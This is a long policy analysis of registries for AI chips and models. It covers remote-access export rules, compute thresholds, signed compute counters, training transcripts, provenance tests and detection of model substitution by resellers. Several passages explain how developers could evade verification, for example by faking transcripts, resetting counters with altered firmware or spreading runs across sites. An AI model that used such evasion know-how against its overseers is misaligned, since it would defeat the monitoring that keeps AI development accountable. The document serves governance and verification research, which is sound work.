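Since 19 November 2026, US export law has taken account of who rents a chip as well as who buys it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires anyone who exports advanced AI chips or passes them on abroad to get a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that gives companies from listed countries access to a "significant volume" of computing power. The rule sets that volume at more than 12 million TPP.

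The listed countries are Macau and 24 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese company can't escape it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. The rule also covers a customer from an unlisted country that acts as a middleman for a company from a listed one, whether by training models for it, helping to train them or providing models to it.

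The law firms' summaries leave unclear whether the threshold applies to each company or to all companies from listed countries combined. Holland & Knight describe a total for "companies", while Katten refers to a single company. If four unrelated Chinese companies each rented 4 million TPP from the same data centre, their total would exceed the threshold, although no single company would exceed it.

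The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips in them have not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent the same chips in Virginia without anyone needing a licence under it.

The rule also excludes commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The exclusion doesn't cover systems that generate new text, images or software. Katten warns that the rule's introduction seems to end this exclusion after 90 days and advises companies to confirm that it is available before relying on it.

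The licence requirement can also arise after delivery. Suppose Northmere buys 2,000 chips for European customers and a year later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. The chips haven't moved and Northmere still owns them, but the bureau treats the change of use as a transfer that needs its permission. A registry built to enforce this rule would have to record such changes of use.

Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to listed companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The bureau will decide applications case by case.

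A smaller data centre may need a licence too. A 2023 rule restricts exports "for an entity" based in a listed country. The bureau now says the rule has always covered chips in a data centre where such a company remotely uses more than half of the computing capacity. On that reading, a site with only 100 advanced chips could fall under the 2023 rule if a Chinese company rented 60 of them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's claims about past arrangements "contestable", so a court may have to settle what the 2023 rule meant.

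### Linked sites

A cloud company can't stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between two buildings that it runs as one. The rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", even if the link is purely digital. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

This definition is harder to apply when the renter divides the chips among suppliers. A developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated cloud companies and connect them with its own software. Even if the ten sites legally counted as linked, no single supplier would see the connection.

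### What suppliers have to find out

The rule makes chip suppliers do much of the work of investigating their customers' clients. A supplier must obtain information about a foreign data centre's checks on its own clients, including whether anyone from a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls those clients. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before selling.

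A data centre's silence about its clients now counts against its supplier, so suppliers gain less by not asking. Previously, a supplier that heard nothing could hope to plead ignorance, unless there were warning signs it had a duty to investigate. The change still doesn't help much against forged ownership papers.

Suppliers that ship without a licence must also warn the buyer that switching to a restricted use later will need the bureau's permission. Katten advises data centre operators to track how much computing power each group of related customers has across linked sites. An operator that follows this advice will have a small registry of renters, though the rule doesn't require the operator to send it to the government.

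The government does get regular reports from another part of the rule. Exports of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because the bureau thinks the chips are especially likely to be diverted from there, and it can add more countries. No licence is necessary under this part if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, but the exporter must then report its transactions every month. According to the National Law Review (2026), each report includes:

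- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents;
- the final destination and any additional end users;
- the product's name, stock number and export classification;
- its TPP, the quantity and the date.

The reports are due by the first business day of the following month. They are nearly a registry of the quantities in these shipments, but they don't include chip serial numbers, so an inspector couldn't use them to tell whether a particular chip in Malaysia had been reported. They also describe the sale, not what renters do with the chips afterwards.

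The government may learn more about exempt uses than about ordinary ones. A supplier that relies on the exclusion for recommender systems must tell the Bureau of Industry and Security who the customer is, how much computing power it receives and what checks the supplier made. A supplier that rents the same number of chips to a French bank doesn't have to file anything similar. Under a related requirement in an earlier bureau rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), applicants for licences to sell certain chips to China must list remote users from some countries.

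### What 12 million TPP can train

The National Law Review calculates that it takes 758 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips to exceed 12 million TPP, close to the estimate of 750 given earlier. With the newer B200, 334 chips are enough. For 16-bit numbers, the peak speed at the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second = 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second

At 40 per cent utilisation, the chips would perform 3 × 10^17 operations per second. The table shows how long they would take to reach some of the amounts of training compute that appear in laws and proposals.

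| Training compute | Where the figure comes from | Time needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^22 FLOP | Training needs approval under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues | About 9 hours |
| 10^23 FLOP | McKernon and colleagues' condition for models in high-risk fields | About 4 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | The same treaty bans training above this level | About 39 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU threshold | Just over 1 year |
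| 10^26 FLOP | New York threshold | About 10.6 years |

Training with 8-bit numbers would roughly halve these times. The threshold is therefore low enough to keep a single renter from training one of the largest models in a reasonable time, but a renter could still train much smaller ones. A company below the threshold could also fine-tune a powerful model that someone else had released.

The bureau says it is concerned about running models as well as training them, but the threshold restricts running them less than training them. Producing one token takes about two operations per active parameter. Even at 10 per cent utilisation, chips at the threshold could produce about 80 billion tokens a day from a model with 40 billion active parameters.

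None of these calculations shows what a particular renter did. A company renting 700 H100s might use them for a year to train one model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather, and its rental contract could look the same in each case.

### The operator's own log

A registry could most easily get a record of use from what data centres already keep. To bill its customers, a cloud company has to track which chips each one rented and for how long. It could add each customer's stated purpose and how busy the chips were, then send the registry a summary.

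Officials can check parts of such a log without trusting the operator. The customer should have a matching invoice and bank payment. An electricity supplier's meter can show whether a supposedly idle building is drawing enough power to run 10,000 chips. The connections between chips also provide clues, because training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while answering questions can be done on many small groups of chips that exchange little data with other groups.

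These checks work best against careless or isolated lies. If the operator and the renter cooperate, they can agree on a false purpose and produce invoices to fit it. Even an honest operator may not know the purpose, because customers often have good reasons to keep their data and software private. The log can then show who was paying for the chips, but the registry still has to rely on the renter's declaration of what they were used for.

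### Signed totals of computation

The chip itself could provide a stronger record. Its firmware could count the operations the chip performs and sign the total with the same kind of hardware key that attestation relies on. Inspectors could compare readings from January and June to see how much computation the chip had done in between. The chip wouldn't need a permanent internet connection, and it would keep the total when switched off.

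Signed totals would let the official measure utilisation instead of guessing it. At peak speed, 10,000 H100s could perform about 3.2 × 10^26 operations in a year. If their signed totals for that year came to 2 × 10^25, the official could rule out a training run of 10^26 operations on those chips, however the holder described its work.

A high total is harder to interpret. In the earlier example, Alder Labs' model took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, but the company could have claimed 9.5 × 10^25 to stay below New York's threshold. Signed totals from its rented chips would show the larger number, but Alder could reply that the extra computation went to failed experiments or to answering customers' questions.

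It could also claim that its chips did some calculations twice. Developers who are short of memory often have chips recalculate some intermediate results instead of storing them. This can raise the number of operations from six per parameter per token to about eight, so the chips could record almost 1.3 × 10^26 operations for a run that comes to 9.5 × 10^25 by the standard formula. Alder's false figure would then be consistent with the signed totals. To check this claim, officials would need evidence of the training itself.

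The totals are also only as reliable as the firmware. An owner who could install an old or altered version might reset the counter or make it undercount.

### Training transcripts

A training transcript is a record of a training run that is detailed enough for someone else to repeat parts of it. It includes the training data in the order the model saw it, the settings, and copies of the weights saved along the way. Shavit's plan uses transcripts to explain what inspectors find on the chips:

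1. While a chip is working, its firmware occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory, in a form that inspectors can retrieve later. A short mathematical fingerprint of the weights would take less space and wouldn't reveal the model.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run.
3. Inspectors choose a random sample of chips from the registry and collect their snapshots.
4. For every snapshot, the developer has to produce a transcript of the run that led to those weights.
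5. The checker repeats randomly chosen parts of the transcript. It loads one saved copy of the weights, trains on the listed data for a short stretch, and compares the result with the next saved copy.
6. If the transcript holds up, inspectors examine whether the training followed the rules, for example on the amount of computation or the kind of data.

The plan needs both the snapshots and the transcripts. If a developer only had to provide transcripts, it could hand over genuine records of its permitted training and leave out the rest. Inspectors also need the transcripts because the snapshots are long lists of numbers that don't show how the developer arrived at them.

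Suppose a developer has 10,000 registered H100s and secretly trains a model on 1,000 of them for 30 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, the run would use about 10^24 FLOP. One chip in ten would hold traces of the run, so by the sampling formula given earlier, inspectors who examined 29 chips would have a 95 per cent chance of choosing at least one that was used in it.

If the developer tried to hide the run by rotating it around all 10,000 chips, with each chip taking part for only three days, the run would be easier to detect. Extra chips help to hide the run only if they take no part in it. If the firmware saved an average of one snapshot a day at unpredictable times, about 95 per cent of the chips would end up with at least one snapshot from the run.

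### How a developer might fake a transcript

Repeating an entire training run would take as much computing as the original, so the checker has to sample the run too. If a transcript of a 10^26 FLOP run has 1,000 equal stretches and the checker repeats 30 of them, that takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or almost four months on 750 H100s. If the developer had invented a tenth of the stretches, the checker would have about a 96 per cent chance of repeating at least one false one. If the developer had invented only one, the chance would be 3 per cent.

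This matters when a rule concerns the data. A short stretch of training on dangerous biological data might change what a model can do without taking up much of the run. Checkers could improve their odds of catching this by concentrating on places where the weights changed unexpectedly. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* also proposes recording the data that goes into and out of a cluster, which might expose training data that the developer left out of the transcript.

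Repeating a developer's computation may not give exactly the same result, even if the developer was honest. Chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them slightly differently, and these small differences grow over many steps. The checker therefore has to accept results that are close enough, and a dishonest developer can try to fit a change inside that margin.

The transcript must also account for the starting weights. If a developer started with the weights of a secretly trained model and claimed they were random, every later part of the transcript could be genuine while most of the computation remained hidden. The checker would need proof that the starting weights were random, or another transcript recording how they were produced.

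Some work doesn't fit the plan neatly. A chip running a trained model to answer questions also has weights in its memory, but the renter may not have a training transcript because another company trained the model. Inspectors might accept weights that match a model already public or verified. A weather simulation has no model weights to match, so its user would have to explain the contents of the memory some other way. Developers would also want checkers to repeat the training without seeing valuable data, which adds more difficulties.

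### How much of this is ready

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, is much more cautious about technology for checking what chips do than about location tracking. It concludes that many of the ideal technical solutions for verification aren't feasible yet. Of the records described here, only the operator's log is feasible now, because billing systems already contain most of it and a regulator would mainly need to set a common format.

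Signed totals need a counter that withstands attacks by the chip's owner. Scher and Thiergart doubt whether the H100 can reliably refuse old firmware, and their doubts apply to both this counter and the snapshots in Shavit's plan. Checking transcripts also requires a way to recognise false ones, even for the largest models, without repeating most of the training. Shavit presented this as an open research problem, and his plan is best understood as a description of what engineers would have to build.

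Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could look at the software that assigns work to the chips, see how the chips are connected and question the engineers separately. Such inspections seem realistic for a few dozen very large sites under a treaty whose members badly want it to succeed. They would be much harder at thousands of smaller sites, where a renter might have the chips for only a weekend.

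### Training across many sites

The more easily developers can spread training over many sites, the less anyone can infer from the size of a single cluster. Ten groups of 750 H100s, each at the US threshold, could together perform 10^26 operations in just over a year at 40 per cent utilisation. If slow connections between the sites halved utilisation, this would take just over two years.

Spreading the work out doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs, though. A nearly complete registry that recorded renters could show the total across all ten groups, and if it also recorded the renters' parent companies, using ten subsidiaries wouldn't hide that total. A registry that recorded only owners would list ten unrelated cloud companies, none of which had enough chips to attract attention.

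The developer could instead use chips missing from the registry, so the number missing matters more than the percentage. If a registry listed 99 per cent of a million H100s, the missing 10,000 would be more than enough for the run in this example. If it listed 99.9 per cent, even a developer that gathered all 1,000 missing chips and lost no speed from working across many sites would need almost eight years to reach 10^26.

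## Whether a model can be matched to its entry

The registry's rules have to define which changes make a model a different model before anyone can check it against its entry. A model is software that its developer may change every few weeks, whereas a chip keeps its ID when its user loads new software.

### What counts as the same model

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists what a company selling access to a model might run instead of the one it advertises, including a smaller model from the same family, a model from another family, a fine-tuned variant or a quantised version. Quantising rounds a model's weights so that it takes less memory and costs less to run. Most customers would accept a lightly quantised model as the same model, but few would accept one from another family.

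Developers also merge models by combining their weights, and distil them by training a new model on an existing one's answers. Anyone who runs a model can add a system prompt, a set of instructions that accompanies every user's request. A system prompt can change the model's answers a great deal without changing its weights. The last column of the table gives a way a registry might treat each change.

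| Change | Do the weights change? | What links the result to the original? | Reasonable treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New system prompt | No | Identical weights | Same entry; report the prompt if it affects safeguards |
| Quantising | Yes, slightly | Similar weights and answers | New version in the same entry |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Similar weights, and usually similar answers | New version, with safety tests repeated |
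| Merging | Yes | Similarity to each parent | New entry naming every parent |
| Distillation | Entirely new weights | Similar answers only | New entry naming the model that supplied the answers |

The 20 per cent rule proposed by McKernon and colleagues would miss some dangerous changes from fine-tuning if it covered only size, data and computation. Alder Labs' fictional model was trained on 30 trillion tokens, so fine-tuning it on another billion would add only about 0.003 per cent to the data, but could be enough to stop the model refusing dangerous requests. McKernon and colleagues would therefore also require a complete submission when a version scored 20 per cent higher on a test of a dangerous ability, or passed a fixed mark such as 80 per cent on a test of whether it can copy itself. They concede that reliable tests of this kind don't exist yet. Until they do, a simpler rule would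 be to repeat the safety tests after any change to the weights and report the results, even if the rest of the entry stayed the same.

### Hashes of the weights

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single digit in the file produces an unrelated string, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. If the hash of a hospital's copy of a model matches the one in the registry, the hospital has exactly the registered weights.

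A mismatch proves much less. Rounding the weights, training for one more step, or saving the same weights in another file format all change the hash. Anyone with the file can also change the hash without affecting the model's answers, by reordering the small processing units within a layer along with their connections. The model then does the same calculations in a different order, so a thief could use this method to make a stolen model look new.

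The checker also needs the weights file. A company that sells access over the internet keeps the weights on its own servers, so it could register the right hash and run a different model.

### Tests of descent

When the hashes differ, a statistical test can help determine whether one model came from the other. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that compares the models' weights. Developers normally start training from random weights, so the fifth unit in one model's layer should resemble the fifth unit in a separately trained model no more than it resembles any other unit there. The test pairs each unit with a similar one in the other model. If the models are unrelated, the pairing is random, whereas in a fine-tuned copy the first unit pairs with the first, the second with the second, and so on. Even ten units can be paired in 3,628,800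 ways, so a complete match between them is unlikely to be chance, and real layers have thousands of units.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2. The test identified all 69 related pairs, including those involving a model made by training its parent on 750 billion more tokens. It also gives an exact probability that unrelated models would look this similar, which would be useful in a dispute.

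Shuffling the units defeats this test too, so Zhu and colleagues built another that first lines the units up by how they respond to inputs. The new test works on models with different architectures, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B went into the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. It doesn't give an exact probability, but its results on 141 unrelated pairs were close to what an exact test would give. Neither test links a distilled model to the one it learned from, because the distilled model started from its own random weights.

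Officials who can't get a model's weights have to compare its answers with those of the registered model. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends short random prompts to both models and counts how often they produce the same next token. It then checks whether this rate of agreement is higher than the rate with a set of unrelated models. On two collections totalling more than 600 models, 90 to 95 per cent of the pairs that the test flagged were related, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of all the related pairs. The largest of these models had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the models that a registry would cover. Unrelated models trained on similar data can also agree, and heavy fine-tuning can erase the resemblance between related ones.

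*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) describes a way to tell whether two models are related by checking whether they make the same mistakes. The suspect model answers 40 multiple-choice questions that the original consistently gets wrong in a way that an unrelated model rarely does. The paper tests this method on 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, including fine-tuned, merged, quantised and distilled ones. With the cut-off set to flag 1 per cent of unrelated pairs, the method caught 87.8 per cent of related ones. In a separate test with various system prompts and other settings, it caught 93.5 per cent.

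On the same 770 pairs and with the same cut-off, Nikolić and colleagues' method caught only 19.4 per cent. Much of the difference arose because the researchers gave many of the suspect models the questions in a chat format that the original model hadn't used. When every model received plain text, the older method ranked a related pair above an unrelated one 98.8 per cent of the time, up from 55.6 per cent. A published accuracy figure may therefore be a poor guide to how a test will perform on a service that officials don't control.

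At a 1 per cent error rate, officials who compared one suspicious model with 500 unrelated entries would get five false matches on average. Zhang, Safronov and Martin say that nobody should use their scores as the only basis for enforcement. They also assume that the model's owner hasn't prepared for the test. Their questions come from a public set, so an owner who knew this could retrain the model to answer them differently. A registry would have to write its own questions and keep them secret.

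*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test that uses the order of the training data. Every training example affects the finished model, but later examples partly overwrite the effects of earlier ones. If a suspect model's answers reflect the order of another developer's training data, that is strong evidence that the suspect model descends from that developer's model. The developer needs a record of the order, which a training transcript would contain.

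### Checking a model served over the internet

Customers who pay for a model by name usually see only its answers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models at each of three unofficial services that resell access to models such as OpenAI's GPT-5. A program called LLMmap sent chosen questions and compared the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers most resembled those of a model other than the one advertised. At two services, the answers from "GPT-5" most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download.

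Zhang, Jiang and colleagues set up six services to measure the errors, three honest and three that secretly used another model. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest services 3 per cent of the time and missed the dishonest ones 5 per cent of the time. For Model Equality Testing, which checks whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model, the corresponding rates were 4.67 and 18.67 per cent. Six services is a small sample. The researchers treat a match as support for a model's identity, not proof.

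A seller is harder to catch if it substitutes a cheaper model for only some requests. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, look for individual answers that the advertised model would have been very unlikely to write. They run their own copy of that model and calculate how surprising it finds each answer:

score = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

An answer scoring above 3 counts as suspicious. Honest sellers use different settings, particularly temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words. The test therefore adjusts for temperature first and allows a few suspicious answers. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, one of the two models studied, it flags a seller if more than seven of 200 are suspicious.

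Mei and colleagues tested 26 apparently honest services. Most had false-alarm rates far below 1 per cent, but the highest was 6.9 per cent, or about one failed audit in 14. They also simulated sellers that replaced a tenth of their answers. In 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings, 200 requests had at least a 69 per cent chance of detecting the replacements. The requests for each audit cost less than 16 US cents in total. Under the same conditions, their version of Model Equality Testing caught none of the substitutions they tried it on.

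The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. When it came from the developer's own platform and gave long answers, the chance of detection never exceeded 7 per cent, even when it supplied a quarter of the answers. This is a problem for a registry because a developer that wanted to avoid updating its entry would most likely replace the registered version with a closely related one.

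System prompts cause the opposite problem. One service openly added its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79 per cent of audits with short answers and 99 per cent of audits with long ones. These flags are false alarms if the registry entry covers only the weights. But if the registered safety results depend on a particular system prompt, officials would want to know that the service uses a different one.

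Mei and colleagues' test needs a copy of the weights. If the weights are private, a customer could instead compare a reseller's answers with those of the developer's official service, as Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did. But this doesn't work if the developer is under suspicion, because its official service is what needs checking. Officials could question the model when the developer registers it and store the answers for later comparison, but they would still have to trust that the developer had shown them the right model.

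*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that methods relying only on answers often fail against realistic substitution, while many stronger ones need access that outside auditors don't have. Mei and colleagues also cite a 2026 study that showed how a service could fake a model's fingerprint. Hardware would provide more reliable proof. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that can sign a statement about what it has loaded. This is attestation applied to a model, and the statement could include the hash of the weights. Such attestation would depend on the developer's cooperation and on hardware that its owner can't tamper with.

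### Whether training compute picks out the right models

All these checks assume that the model has an entry. Under many existing and proposed rules, whether it has one depends on how much compute was used to train it. The main objection to this criterion is that a model can be dangerous without a large training run of its own. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four ways a developer can get advanced abilities while staying below a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, enlarging an existing model, and letting the model use much more computation when it answers.

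Distillation can also keep a capable model below a compute threshold. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) says that it "decouples deployment capabilities from the original training run". Training a student model with 30 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of a stronger model's answers would take about 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a two-hundredth of New York's threshold of 10^26. If the stronger model has 600 billion active parameters, generating those answers would take about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly seven times as much as training the student. Even if a rule counted both, the total would be far below the threshold. A rule that also counted the stronger model's original training would cover almost every student of a large model, including harmless ones.

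Computation after training also makes a model's identity less informative, because the same weights can perform at very different levels depending on how much of it they use. Ball and Ramakrishnan say these thresholds ignore this computation. One company might let a model attempt a problem once, while another lets it make 10,000 attempts and keeps the best. Both models would have the same hash and the same training compute. *Beyond Training* compared existing thresholds and found that none imposes a duty based on how much computation a model uses when it runs.

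*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives one reason not to exaggerate this problem. Many methods of using extra computation stop helping after a point, and getting past that point takes substantial research. Someone with a model as old as GPT-4 might therefore be unable to make good use of 100,000 times the computation. The essay suggests keeping the threshold of 10^26 FLOP for most models and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models given later training to benefit from long reasoning. This is sensible, but the lower threshold would cover many more models, and officials would have to decide which kinds of later training count.

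Another reply, in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), is to count all of a model's computation, including what it needs to answer its users. Cloud companies could report when the total passed a limit. The paper acknowledges that this would be more intrusive, since the companies would have to learn what their customers were using the chips for. It could also catch models that were popular rather than dangerous. A model with 40 billion active parameters and 10^25 FLOP of training would pass 10^26 FLOP in under four months if its users generated 10 trillion tokens a day. A limit on the computation used for a single task would track the danger more closely, but nobody outside the company running the model could easily measure that computation.

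Counting fine-tuning and other later training is more practical, since McKernon and colleagues already ask for it. Even this relies on good records, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that companies don't necessarily track the exact computation behind their models.

A registry could also use criteria other than compute. A criterion based on dangerous abilities would work only if testing were compulsory, since developers could otherwise choose not to test for them. A revenue criterion would be easy to check against a company's accounts, but would miss a powerful model that its developer gave away or used only internally. A compute threshold is most reasonable as a first filter. Developers would have to register and test any model above it, and officials could add smaller models when tests or monitoring revealed a problem.

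### What chip records add

A chip registry can't identify a model, but it can show that a claim about training is impossible. The calculation is:

training compute ≤ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

An owner of 20,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation gets:

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 6 × 10^25 FLOP

If officials have measured the utilisation, a claim to have used more compute than this on those chips in that time is false. If 40 per cent is only a typical figure, a claim of 10^26 FLOP would imply utilisation of about 64 per cent, which is suspicious but possible. A claim of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would require the chips to run faster than their peak speed on 16-bit numbers.

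A developer hiding where its model came from has a reason to overstate its training compute, unlike one trying to avoid registration. Nikolić and colleagues describe a start-up that fine-tunes another company's model and says it trained its own from scratch. Suppose the start-up says it trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, which would take 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If chip records show that it had only 500 H100s for 60 days, it could have performed about 10^24 operations at 40 per cent utilisation, and too few even at peak speed on 8-bit numbers. Either it used other chips or its claim is false, and testing whether its model was derived from the other company's could help to decide which.

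Over a full year, the 20,000 chips could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations, well above New York's threshold, but that doesn't show that the owner trained one large model. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites a report that running models took about four times as much computation as training them. At that ratio, only 5 × 10^25 of the year's operations would have gone to training, too few for even one model above the threshold.

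### Models used only inside a company

Nobody outside a company can send questions to a model the company hasn't released, so tests based on the model's answers require the company's help. The proposal by McKernon and colleagues wouldn't require an entry for such a model. A rule that required one would have to rely on inspections, employees and chip records.

Chip records could give officials a reason to question a developer. Suppose a developer's chips performed 3 × 10^26 operations in a year, and training its registered models and running models for customers account for half. The rest may have gone to failed experiments or to an unreleased model. Inspectors could then visit and calculate the hash of every model file the servers were loading. An unfamiliar hash wouldn't prove much by itself, because developers save many copies of a model during training, each with a different hash. The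 developer would have to say which model each file belonged to, and inspectors could test the weights to check whether the files were related.

### Copies of open-weight models

Matching is easiest for models that anyone can download. Every unaltered copy has the same hash, so a business can find the original entry without the developer's help. The registry still wouldn't show how many copies exist or who is running them. McKernon and colleagues point out that if officials discovered a serious danger, they would have no single point at which to cut off access.

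Altered copies can escape registration. Fine-tuning a model with 30 billion parameters on a billion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP. Eight H100s could do it in about 16 hours at 40 per cent utilisation, and CNAS's plan would exempt a purchase of eight chips from its registry. The fine-tuning also uses far less compute than every threshold mentioned so far, unless the rule also counts compute from the original training. Shavit accepts that his monitoring plan wouldn't cover fine-tuning on this scale, and that covering it would mean policing people's own computers.

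A registry could require anyone who offers an altered model to the public to name the model it was made from. This would be a small burden, and tests on the weights could catch many false answers. The requirement would not cover anyone who kept an altered model private.

### When the model matches but the test results don't

Confirming a model's identity doesn't confirm the rest of its entry. At one unofficial service that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues investigated, answers sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash matched that model's fingerprint about as closely as the official service's did. Yet the unofficial service answered only about 37 per cent of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84 per cent for the official one. When the researchers disguised harmful requests by reversing the letters, the official service's answers scored 0.90 for harmfulness on one set of requests,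 while those from all three unofficial services scored about 0.67. The researchers couldn't establish the cause of these differences. The fingerprint may have been wrong, or the services may have run the right model with different settings.

An entry should therefore record the conditions of each safety test as well as the hash of the tested model. The conditions include the system prompt, the safeguards in place and how much computation the model could use for each answer. Alder Labs could still submit a correct hash with results from tests it chose because they were easy to pass. Officials would have to read the tests to notice this, and run harder ones on the registered file to find out what the model can do.

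## Whether the records can be kept without exposing secrets or private owners

Most of the checks described so far work better when officials can see more, such as a cloud company's customer list or the weights of an unreleased model. But a thief, a competitor or a foreign government might want any of that extra information too.

### Who could be harmed by which field

| Field | Who might want it | What they could do with it |
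| --- | --- | --- |
| Address of a cluster | Thieves, saboteurs, hostile states | Steal the chips or choose a target |
| Total computation | Competitors, rival governments | Work out what it would cost to match a model |
| Architecture and training data | Competitors | Copy the methods |
| Staff with access to the weights | Spies | Bribe, threaten or hack them |
| Renters of the chips | Rival cloud companies | Poach customers or guess their plans |
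| Name and address of a small owner | Burglars, or an official with a grudge | Rob or harass a private person |

Cloud companies publish little about where their large data centres are or what they hold, according to Sastry and colleagues. Satellites can spot a large data centre, so its location is often less secret than the number of chips inside. Developers have also become more secretive about training compute, and some of the figures a regulator might want are known to only a few of their employees.

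Collecting the records in one place adds to the danger. Sastry and colleagues call a regulator's pooled data a "uniquely attractive target for commercial and sovereign espionage". The data could also leak if an official takes a job with a competitor and remembers what was in the files.

### Recording less

The simplest way to protect small owners is to leave them out of the registry. Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022 AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so a registry limited to them would exclude almost everyone's computers. But officials couldn't see what happens below the cut-off, where eight H100s can fine-tune a fairly large model in a day. The exemption may also become harder to define if people learn to train powerful models on linked gaming chips.

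For larger owners, a registry could publish totals instead of individual entries, but a total can still reveal how many chips one company has. Suppose only two companies in a small country own H100s and the government publishes a total of 30,000. The company with 10,000 can work out that its rival has 20,000. A range of 10,000 to 50,000 would protect both companies, but it would stay the same if 5,000 chips disappeared. Totals are therefore suitable for publication, but officials looking for missing chips need the individual entries.

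Governments might also exchange totals to reassure each other. Sastry and colleagues cite the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when mistaken estimates of Soviet missiles created political pressure for the United States to build more of its own. But openness could alarm a government that discovered it was behind, and Sastry and colleagues accept that openness sometimes makes a race worse.

### Limiting who can look

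Access can depend on an official's job. An inspector might see the chip list for one site, and a clerk who matches sales reports might see chip IDs but no renters' names. But some violations show up only when someone combines the records, such as when a developer spreads its rentals over ten cloud companies. So at least a small team would need wide access, and the registry could log every search the team made.

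Split custody protects against a single dishonest official. The registry encrypts the sensitive fields and divides the key among, say, five offices, so that any three can open a record together. Someone who steals one share learns nothing. But this slows urgent inquiries, and under a treaty, a government that holds enough of the shares could withhold them to block an inspection of its own data centres.

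An owner could also hand over sealed records and open them only when asked. Sastry and colleagues cite a proposal of this kind, called cryptographic escrow, for North Korea's nuclear programme. For chips, it could work as follows:

1. The owner adds a long random number to each entry and gives the registry a hash of the result. Without the random number, anyone with a list of chip IDs could hash each one and look for matches.
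2. Inspectors choose some entries.
3. The owner reveals those entries and their random numbers, and the inspectors check that the hashes match.

If the entries are sealed, the owner can't rewrite one after learning which ones the inspectors have chosen. However, the registry can't search sealed entries for duplicate IDs or compare them with the factory's list, so sealing weakens the check for unregistered chips.

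Public-records law could undo these precautions. In the United States, anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act. The act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, but companies and agencies can end up in court over what qualifies. A law creating a registry could settle the question by exempting the registry's entries from disclosure. The federal act doesn't cover state agencies, so state law determines whether the public can obtain developers' filings in New York.

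### Neutral sites and secure hardware

A checker who repeats part of a training run needs the developer's weights and data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes doing this in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, and calls the trusted computing equipment this requires "a tall order". Each government would suspect that the other had tampered with the chips or the building. The site would have to be large, since repeating even a small sample of a big training run can occupy hundreds of chips for months. It would also be an obvious target because it would hold some of the most valuable files in both countries.

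*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) tries to reduce the amount of equipment that both sides have to trust. A device on the data centre's outside connection would hash and timestamp all the traffic. The hashes don't reveal the traffic, but the operator must later show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. The design doesn't establish whether the work was allowed, so somebody may still have to examine it.

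A trusted execution environment could let officials test a private model without seeing it or revealing their test questions to the developer. Both sides would approve the testing program, the developer would load the weights, and the officials would load their questions. Only the score would come out. Existing chips may not be secure enough against governments, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests adding a separate guard processor in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The paper estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years, and that it could be fitted to existing chips.

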